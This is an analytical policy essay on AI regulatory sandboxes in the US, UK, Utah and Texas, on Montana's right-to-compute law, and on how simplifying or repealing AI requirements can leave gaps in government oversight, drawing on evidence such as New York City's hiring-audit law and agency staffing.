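### The SANDBOX Act

In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the *SANDBOX Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025). The bill would let a company ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to waive or modify agency rules and guidance that hinder an AI product. The waivers would matter most in regulated fields such as medicine and finance.

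A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for a total of ten years. OSTP would have to grant each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement and couldn't correct the problem.

OSTP would have 14 days to send each application to the agency responsible for the rule. The agency would then have 90 days to decide, with one possible extension of 30 days. If it did not answer in time, OSTP would presume that it had no objection. This form of deemed approval would apply even to a rule that Congress had ordered the agency to write.

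An agency could refuse, but Lawfare points out that the company could then appeal to OSTP, which would have the final word. OSTP could also request a waiver itself, and any company could then apply to use it. If the agency refused OSTP's request, OSTP's director would decide whether to overrule that refusal. The agency that knows most about a danger could therefore be overruled by an office whose task under the bill is to promote AI development.

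Cruz says a sandbox "is not a free pass", according to IAPP's *US senator aims to advance US AI leadership*. The bill would require companies to warn customers about the risks and report harmful incidents within 72 hours. Consumers would keep their existing rights to sue for actual damages. But the government could not punish a company for violating a waived rule as long as the company kept to its agreement.

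Supervision would also be light. A company with a two-year waiver would report 40 days after the start, about a month after the halfway point and a month before the end. Almost a year would pass between the first two reports. The bill lets OSTP revoke a waiver if a company breaks its agreement and does not correct the problem within 30 days. It does not let OSTP revoke one just because the product turns out to be dangerous, so officials would have to write that power into each agreement.

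Waivers could also lead to permanent repeal. Each year, OSTP would send Congress a list of rules it wanted to amend or abolish, including rules that agencies had refused to waive. The House would debate the list for no more than two hours. A successful trial could justify removing an outdated rule, but success in a small trial with extra supervision doesn't show that every company could safely do without the rule.

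The consumer group NCLC joined others in opposing the SANDBOX Act in its *Letter opposing S.2750 (Cruz)*. The *SANDBOX Act* (2025) entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the bill as a proposal in February 2026. Like other pending bills, it will lapse in January 2027 if Congress hasn't passed it.

### The UK's AI Growth Lab

The British government's proposed AI Growth Lab would let companies sell AI products and services under close supervision while the government modifies rules that stand in the way. If a trial goes well, ministers could propose making the change permanent. The government asked for views on the lab between October 2025 and January 2026. In a written answer in June, a minister confirmed plans to legislate for it (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In July, the government was still seeking the necessary powers through a Regulating for Growth Bill,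 and the lab had no participants.

The government intends to set "red lines" that no trial may cross. According to the law firm Wiggin, these would include consumer protection, safety provisions, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property. If ministers define a safety provision as any rule that reduces the chance of injury, the lab could not relax many rules on medicines or ships, two of the fields where the government hopes to use sandboxes. In a House of Lords debate in March, Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether safety obligations would be among the rules that the lab could never modify. The minister replied that the lab would have safeguards (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

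Liability is also unsettled. Luke Scanlon of the law firm Pinsent Masons wants the government to clarify who is responsible if something goes wrong, partly because businesses will invest more if they know.

### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah has the most experience with AI waivers. Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), a company signs an agreement with the state's AI office and the agency that regulates its field. The agreement lasts up to 12 months and can be extended twice, for a year each time. The state must audit the company regularly and can end the agreement at any time for any reason. Because the agency has to sign, Utah's AI office cannot overrule it, whereas OSTP could overrule agencies under Cruz's bill.

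At least seven companies have signed such agreements since 2024. The best known is Doctronic, whose AI system has handled requests to renew prescriptions since January 2026. It can renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines but may not start a new one or change a dose. In the first phase, a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second phase, the AI can send renewals directly to the pharmacist, and doctors review its decisions afterwards.

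KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the state's Medical Licensing Board learned of the agreement only after it was made. In April a majority of its members asked the state to suspend the pilot because renewing a prescription requires a doctor's judgment. The state refused because doctors were still reviewing every decision. The board has since set up a working group that comments on proposals.

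TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarizes the state's published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the rest. Without prior review by a doctor, about 6.5% of all requests would have led to a renewal based on information that a doctor considered incomplete.

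Utah set a stricter standard for Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. Doctors must agree with more than 98% of its decisions on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to a summary from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The first threshold allows at most four disagreements. If Doctronic's results measured agreement in the same way, its 9% disagreement rate would mean 22 or 23 in 250 requests.

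Even a perfect score on 250 cases would reveal little about rare harm. An AI that made a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 renewals would have a 78% chance of making none in the first 250. Utah sensibly raised the requirement for advancing to the second phase, which was originally 250 prescriptions in total. Doctronic now needs 250 in each group of medicines. The state also removed two drugs from its list.

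On October 5, 2026, Utah announced three more pilots, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). August AI will renew prescriptions, Expect Fitness will plan pelvic floor physical therapy, and Nolla Health will diagnose and treat mild to moderate acne. Unlike Doctronic, the last two can begin a treatment. At first, two doctors must approve each of Nolla's prescriptions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, serious incidents must be reported to the state within 24 hours, and after one, every decision must go back to human review.

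Utah officials learn more than they would by enforcing the old rules, which would have kept these products out of use. They receive monthly reports on each pilot and can test a product themselves before signing an agreement, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*. Patients keep their right to sue, and the companies must carry insurance or set aside money for claims. But Michelle Mello of Stanford, whom TechTarget cites, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if its errors injure patients. She also warned that companies may later make large changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny.

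### Texas

Texas's sandbox is broader, and its statute requires less supervision. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2025), in force since January 2026, lets approved companies test AI without a license, registration or other authorization that state law would normally require. A trial can last 36 months, and officials can extend it for good cause with no stated limit. The state can't punish violations of the waived laws, but it also can't waive its own AI prohibitions, such as the ban on designing AI to encourage self-harm or crime.

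Participants must report every quarter on performance, risks and feedback from users. The statute sets no deadline for reporting an accident, so officials might not learn of an injury early in a quarter for almost three months. The statute also doesn't mention private lawsuits, which presumably remain possible. A new AI council is supposed to help run the program and can recommend removing a dangerous participant, but the state had not appointed its members by August 2026, according to GovTech's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies*. The six agencies in that title are in a separate sandbox for the public sector.

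| Sandbox | Rules suspended | What officials learn, compared with the ordinary rule | Who pays for harm | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Few, though good-faith participants avoid fines | More, because they see tests before sale | The company | National sandboxes due by August 2027 |
| SANDBOX Act | Federal agency rules | Less, if the waived rule required evidence before sale | The company, at least for consumers' actual losses | None, since it is only a bill |
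| UK AI Growth Lab | Chosen for each trial | Depends on the terms | Unsettled | None by July 2026 |
| Utah | State rules named in each agreement | More, through audits and monthly reports | The company and possibly the supervising doctor | At least seven companies since 2024 |
| Texas | State licensing and other rules | Depends on the quarterly reports | Presumably the company | Six agencies, in a separate program |

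### What the evidence measures

Supporters often cite sandboxes for financial technology, which more than fifty countries have set up, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*. The best-known study, *Inside the regulatory sandbox* by Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), examined the one that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened in 2016. Firms that entered raised about 15% more capital than firms that did not, and their chance of raising any capital increased by 50%. The regulator's own 2017 review reported that about 90% of the firms that finished testing in the first group were moving toward a wider launch.

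These results suggest that sandboxes help young companies find investors and reach customers. They don't show whether customers were safer, since neither figure counts losses or complaints. Investors may also treat a place in the sandbox as official approval, which would raise funding even if the trial revealed nothing about the product. The British government's case for its new powers has the same limitation. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *New regulatory sandbox powers*, the government cites investor confidence and faster launches in Singapore and Canada.

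Utah's figures come closer to measuring safety, but they track how often doctors agreed with the AI rather than what happened to patients afterwards. The state's older sandbox for legal services had a better measure. Participants reported both the services they delivered and the complaints of harm they received, so officials could calculate a rate of complaints per service. An AI sandbox could calculate similar rates for hospital admissions or wrong prescriptions and compare them with the rates in ordinary practice.

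### "Right to compute" laws

Unlike a sandbox, which temporarily suspends certain rules for a particular company, a "right to compute" law permanently limits which rules a state may impose on anyone. Montana passed the first in 2025. Its Right to Compute Act requires government restrictions on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. The act defines a compelling government interest as one of the highest order in protecting the public that the government can't achieve by less restrictive means.

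This resembles strict scrutiny, the test that US courts apply to laws restricting fundamental rights, and governments often fail it. If a Montana agency required a permit to train any model using more than 10^26 operations, it would have to show that the danger was serious and that a lighter measure, such as a duty to report, would not be enough. But developers would hold much of the evidence the agency needed, and collecting that evidence is one purpose of a permit.

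The act leaves room for safety rules. Its examples of compelling interests include risk management for AI that controls critical infrastructure, protection against fraud and harmful deepfakes, and action against nuisances from data centers, so a county could still act against a noisy data center. Companies that let AI control critical infrastructure must also write a risk management policy. The examples don't include AI that helps people make weapons or loss of control over a model, but the list isn't exhaustive, so a court could accept these too.

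The act binds local governments and state agencies more tightly than the legislature, which could later pass a licensing law and exempt it from the test. The act does not override federal law. Unlike a sandbox, it produces no reports or trial results that could show whether a rule was necessary.

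## When simplifying a requirement leaves an oversight gap

Once a government abolishes a rule, it is hard to find out whether the rule was necessary, because the reports it required also stop. Officials therefore need to work out what they would lose before abolishing a rule.

Changing a rule leaves an oversight gap when it removes a check, or information relevant to serious harm, that the rule provided or was due to provide, and nothing else supplies it. Letting a company submit the same form online instead of by post only reduces its burden. Delaying a rule leaves a gap until the new start date, and the gap is permanent for any products that are exempt because they went on sale before then. Repealing a rule that never worked changes oversight little, but it ends the chance of fixing the rule.

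An oversight gap can affect the public without affecting officials. After the White House stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June 2026, the center's staff kept testing models internally, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Officials could still check the models, but customers and outside researchers could no longer see the results.

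### Six ways to simplify

Which of a requirement's four benefits officials lose (information, the power to stop, conditions or a record) depends largely on how the government simplifies.

| Way of simplifying | Example | What officials tend to lose | What they tend to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | The end of US federal reporting on large training runs in 2025 | Everything the requirement supplied | Old files, and powers under other laws |
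| Delay | The EU's high-risk rules, postponed by 16 months | All four benefits until the new date | A start date, unless it slips again |
| Narrow | US crash reports that no longer cover some towed cars | Information and records about the excluded cases | Everything about the remaining cases |
| Merge | AI requirements for machines, moving into the EU's machinery law | Any detail that the merged rule leaves out | Most of what the separate rules supplied |
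| Delegate | Boeing employees who certified the 737 MAX for the FAA | First-hand information | The legal power to stop, and perhaps less idea of when to use it |
| Speed up | Approval by default when an agency misses its deadline | The power to refuse after the deadline, and time to set conditions | The application, and so a record |

A deleted requirement is easy to notice, but the effects of delegation and shorter deadlines are harder to judge, because the requirement stays in the law and the agency may issue as many approvals as before. Narrowing is also hard to judge, because officials who no longer hear about a type of case can't easily tell how common it has become. Many reforms combine several methods. The EU's 2026 omnibus, for example, delayed some duties, narrowed others and moved a third group into another law.

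### The argument in four premises

The case that a particular simplification harms safety runs as follows:

1. The requirement produced information or a power to stop something.
2. Companies complied with it, and officials used what they got.
3. Nothing else supplies the same thing.
4. The loss bears on serious harm.

For the first premise, it usually helps to ask what information officials would have received. Under the US reporting rule, they would have received the plans for a large training run. The EU's duty on companies to train their staff in AI gave the authorities no regular reports. Dropping such a duty can still hurt people, because badly trained staff make more mistakes, but officials know about as much as they did before.

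### Whether companies complied: New York City's hiring law

The best evidence on compliance with an AI transparency rule comes from New York City. Since July 2023, the city's Local Law 144 has required a yearly independent audit from employers that use certain software to screen applicants. The auditor compares how the software treats people of different sexes and races. The employer must publish the results and tell applicants that it uses the software.

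For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each to see what a determined job applicant might find. Only 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so other parts of the job market may differ.

The study could not show that any particular employer had broken the law, although these numbers look like mass evasion. The city's rules cover software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the rules apply. An employer without a published audit might use no such software, might never have heard of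 the law, or might be hiding a bad result. The study calls this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One had stopped using the software for jobs in the city.

The published audits were probably more favorable than the unpublished ones. US employers often treat a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' selection rates as a warning sign of discrimination, and only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits fell below it. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market had ratios below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Withholding a bad audit could be sensible for such a client, because the city's fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation,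 while the audit could serve as evidence in a far more expensive discrimination case.

Publication remained rare. Gerchick et al. (2025) looked for every public audit under the law and had found 44 reports by early November 2024.

The city had trouble judging even the audits it could see. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the state comptroller's December 2025 review of the first two years of enforcement. The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations in the same 32. Enforcement depended on complaints, but when the auditors called the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring software, 75% of their test calls never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

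If New York repealed the law, it would lose a few dozen audits and very little enforcement. That is weak evidence that hiring software needs no oversight, because much of the failure came from a detail of the law's design. The city could have required any employer claiming to use no covered software to file a short statement explaining why, which would have given officials a list of exemptions to check. The EU kept a public entry for self-exempted systems for much the same purpose.

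### Whether officials used the information

Reports do little to protect people if no one reads them, and the offices that oversee AI are small. CAISI's $10 million budget has not grown in three years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A House bill would double the budget, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will need closer to $100 million a year. The Associated Press reports that the center lost two directors in 2026, one within days of being hired.

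More money might not be enough. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI's tests of Anthropic's models seem to have had little influence on the decision to force the models offline in June, because nobody in the government has to consider its results. Officials had the information, but the people who made the decision apparently relied on other advice.

The European Commission's AI Office is larger, with more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the units for compliance and for the risks of advanced models have 71 people combined, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. That is progress, but the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose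 models alone by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

National authorities, which supervise most other AI systems, started late. Each EU country had to name a single point of contact by August 2, 2025. In March 2026, the Commission's list included contacts for eight of the 27 countries (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). If the high-risk rules had taken effect in August 2026 as scheduled, some companies might have had trouble finding out which office to send their documents to.

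US export controls, which cover AI chips, provide the clearest evidence of a backlog. The average license took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, according to *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026), a survey for the US-China Business Council. About two thirds of the companies surveyed had applications pending for at least three months, and 31% had some pending for one to two years. Only 31 companies responded, the council's members want faster approvals, and the figures cover many goods besides chips. But Senator Elizabeth Warren, who wants stricter controls, cites the same averages in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July.

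Warren notes that the Commerce Department has lost about a fifth of its staff, and cites reports that the official in charge of export controls holds up applications to review the documents personally. Before Warren's letter, *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the US government's audit office, GAO, had already found that the export bureau had not assessed its long-term staffing needs.

A backlog's effect on safety depends on whether sales are blocked or allowed until officials act. If a company needs a license to ship chips, it can't ship them while its application is pending, so the check still works, though the delay costs the company heavily in lost sales. But the bureau also keeps a list of foreign companies that US firms may not freely supply, and delays in adding suspect companies to it let them keep buying. Officials added 465 entries in 2023 but, according to Warren, none between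 October 9, 2025 and late July 2026.

If officials don't use a report, the government can hire more officials or abolish the report. Abolishing it is better if even a well-staffed agency would have no use for it. The case for abolishing it is much weaker if the same government cut the staff who used to read it. An unread report may also become useful after an accident.

### Whether something else supplies it

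Suppose a state stops requiring AI developers to report the results of internal safety tests. Lawsuits, insurers, government customers and private auditors might each replace part of the information officials used to get.

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over its documents, sometimes in more detail than any regular report, but only after someone has been harmed and has found out whom to sue. A company that no longer has to write up its tests may also have less to hand over, so repealing a rule can weaken the lawsuits that are supposed to replace it. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published by ARI, an advocacy group that favors regulation, argues that compliance with federal AI rules should not shield a developer from liability. This matters for any reform that combines lighter duties with immunity, because it would remove both a requirement and one of its main substitutes.

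An insurer has a reason to ask how a developer tests its models, and it can demand better security before agreeing to cover accidents. But the answers normally stay between the insurer and its client. Insurers also set prices based on past losses, and there have been few from frontier models. They limit what they will pay, too, so an insurer that covers only the first $500 million of damage has little reason to care whether an accident causes $1 billion or $100 billion in damage. And unless the law requires insurance, a careless developer can go without it.

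A government that buys AI can quickly make test results and security a condition of the contract, without a new law. For a large contract, a developer may accept terms that it would fight in a legislature. But those terms bind only companies that want the government's business. They don't cover a model that a developer publishes for everyone, and the next administration can leave them out of new contracts.

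Private audits come closest to replacing a report, because an auditor can look at evidence before anyone gets hurt, but their quality depends on someone writing rules for them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York's hiring rules left it largely to auditors to decide how to get access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, so two honest auditors could reach different conclusions about the same software. Because the market for such audits is undeveloped, ARI wants the government to conduct them first and gradually hand them over to private auditors, while keeping the authority to step in when those auditors fail.

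An auditor can refuse to sign a report, and an insurer can cancel a policy, but neither can order a developer to withdraw a model. A court can, if someone brings a case in time. The third premise is therefore usually true when a reform removes a license. When a reform removes only a reporting requirement, whether the premise holds depends largely on whether the substitute's findings go to an official or stay private.

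### Serious harm and the cost of compliance

Officials can test the fourth premise by asking which decision the missing information would have changed. If a database entry no longer lists the countries where a product is sold, an inspector may need an afternoon to find out. But if nobody reports a planned training run, officials may miss their only chance to ask about security before someone steals the weights, and reporting the run later cannot reverse the theft.

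The loss of oversight has to be weighed against what companies save. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) compares several American cost estimates. Niestadt gives the Commission's original figure for the EU's AI Act, while *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites much higher ones.

| Requirement | Estimated cost | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US reports on large training runs and computing clusters, proposed in 2024 | 5,000 hours a year for up to 15 companies, or about 333 hours each | Commerce Department |
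| The same reports | $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company | Chief executive of Pundi X, a payments company |
| California privacy rules: risk assessments | 120 hours, or $6,768, for each business in the first year | Economists working for the state |
| California privacy rules: automated decisions | $21,874 to $32,810 for each business in the first year | The same economists |
| EU AI Act | At most 10,000 euros for each company | European Commission, when it proposed the Act |
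| EU AI Act | Up to 400,000 euros, or 17% of development costs | Earlier studies of the Act |

The Commission has since accepted that some of its original figures were too low. US trade groups said the same of the 5,000 hours. Rinehart asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer at a company covered by the federal rule, and they estimated between 280 and 1,140 hours for the first year. He takes these answers, and similar ones about California's rules, as a sign that officials underestimate costs. This is weak evidence, because the chatbots measured nothing and one estimate was below the official figure. A 2018 GAO review, which Rinehart also cites, is a better guide. It examined 200 federal paperwork estimates and found large errors in both directions. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

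The number of companies covered matters more than most of these disagreements. California's rules could cover up to 52,326 businesses, and the state's economists estimate that the two provisions in the table would cost about $1 billion in the first year. At the highest estimate of $815,500 for each of 15 companies, the federal reports would have cost about $12.2 million a year. At that price, the reports would pay for themselves if they prevented one $10 billion disaster about every 800 years.

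This calculation leaves out risks that are hard to quantify, such as a leak from a government database of training plans. It also assumes that officials would act on a worrying report. An equivalent calculation isn't possible for New York's hiring law, because nobody knows how many employers should have published an audit or how many applicants the published audits helped.

### When less paperwork improves oversight

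The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) describes the aim of the Commission's digital reforms as compliance at a lower cost that "delivers on the same objectives". A reform can keep such a promise, though critics tend to treat promises like this as cover for deregulation.

A hypothetical agency has ten inspectors, who together work 16,000 hours a year. They spend half of that time processing forms and the rest on inspections, which take 80 hours each, so they complete 100 a year. If the agency merges two reports that ask for the same facts and this halves the time spent on forms, the inspectors gain 4,000 hours, enough for 50 more inspections. Companies save money, and officials observe more directly. The agency loses the extra inspections if the finance ministry responds to the spare hours by cutting two and a half posts.

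The EU is trying reforms of this kind. The Commission has proposed a single mechanism for reporting cybersecurity incidents, which companies now report under several laws. Niestadt describes another proposal that would let organizations wanting to examine high-risk AI apply once and undergo one assessment. A shortage of approved examiners was one reason for delaying the high-risk rules, so less paperwork for examiners could mean more checks on products. But a merged system has to pass information on to the right people. New York's 311 hotline takes complaints about almost everything in the city, and most of the auditors' test calls about hiring software were not routed correctly.

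Making rules cheaper to follow can also improve compliance. *Red Teaming AI Policy* argues that high compliance costs combined with heavy fines encourage companies to follow the letter of the AI Act while avoiding its substance, for example by structuring a product so that a duty does not apply. Companies have less reason to pay lawyers to find such workarounds when complying is quick and cheap.

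A short requirement can provide more oversight than a long one. In a hypothetical example, a law requires every developer to send the government a 60-page safety report before releasing a model. The developer doesn't have to wait for a reply, and the two officials responsible file the reports unread. A reform replaces the report with one line giving the model's name, its release date and whether it exceeded the developer's own limit for hacking skills. An official must answer within ten days, and the developer cannot release the model until the official answers.

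The new rule is shorter but stricter, and it turns a notification into a license. Officials now learn one useful fact in time to act on it, whereas they learned nothing from the 60 pages they used to receive. However, they lose the record of the developer's tests. The law could fix this with little extra burden by requiring developers to keep their results for some years and hand them over on request.

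Now suppose the developer may go ahead if it hears nothing within ten days. The notice is just as short and saves companies just as much. But two busy officials can let every deadline pass without breaking any rule, so the one-line notice can go unread, just as the report did.
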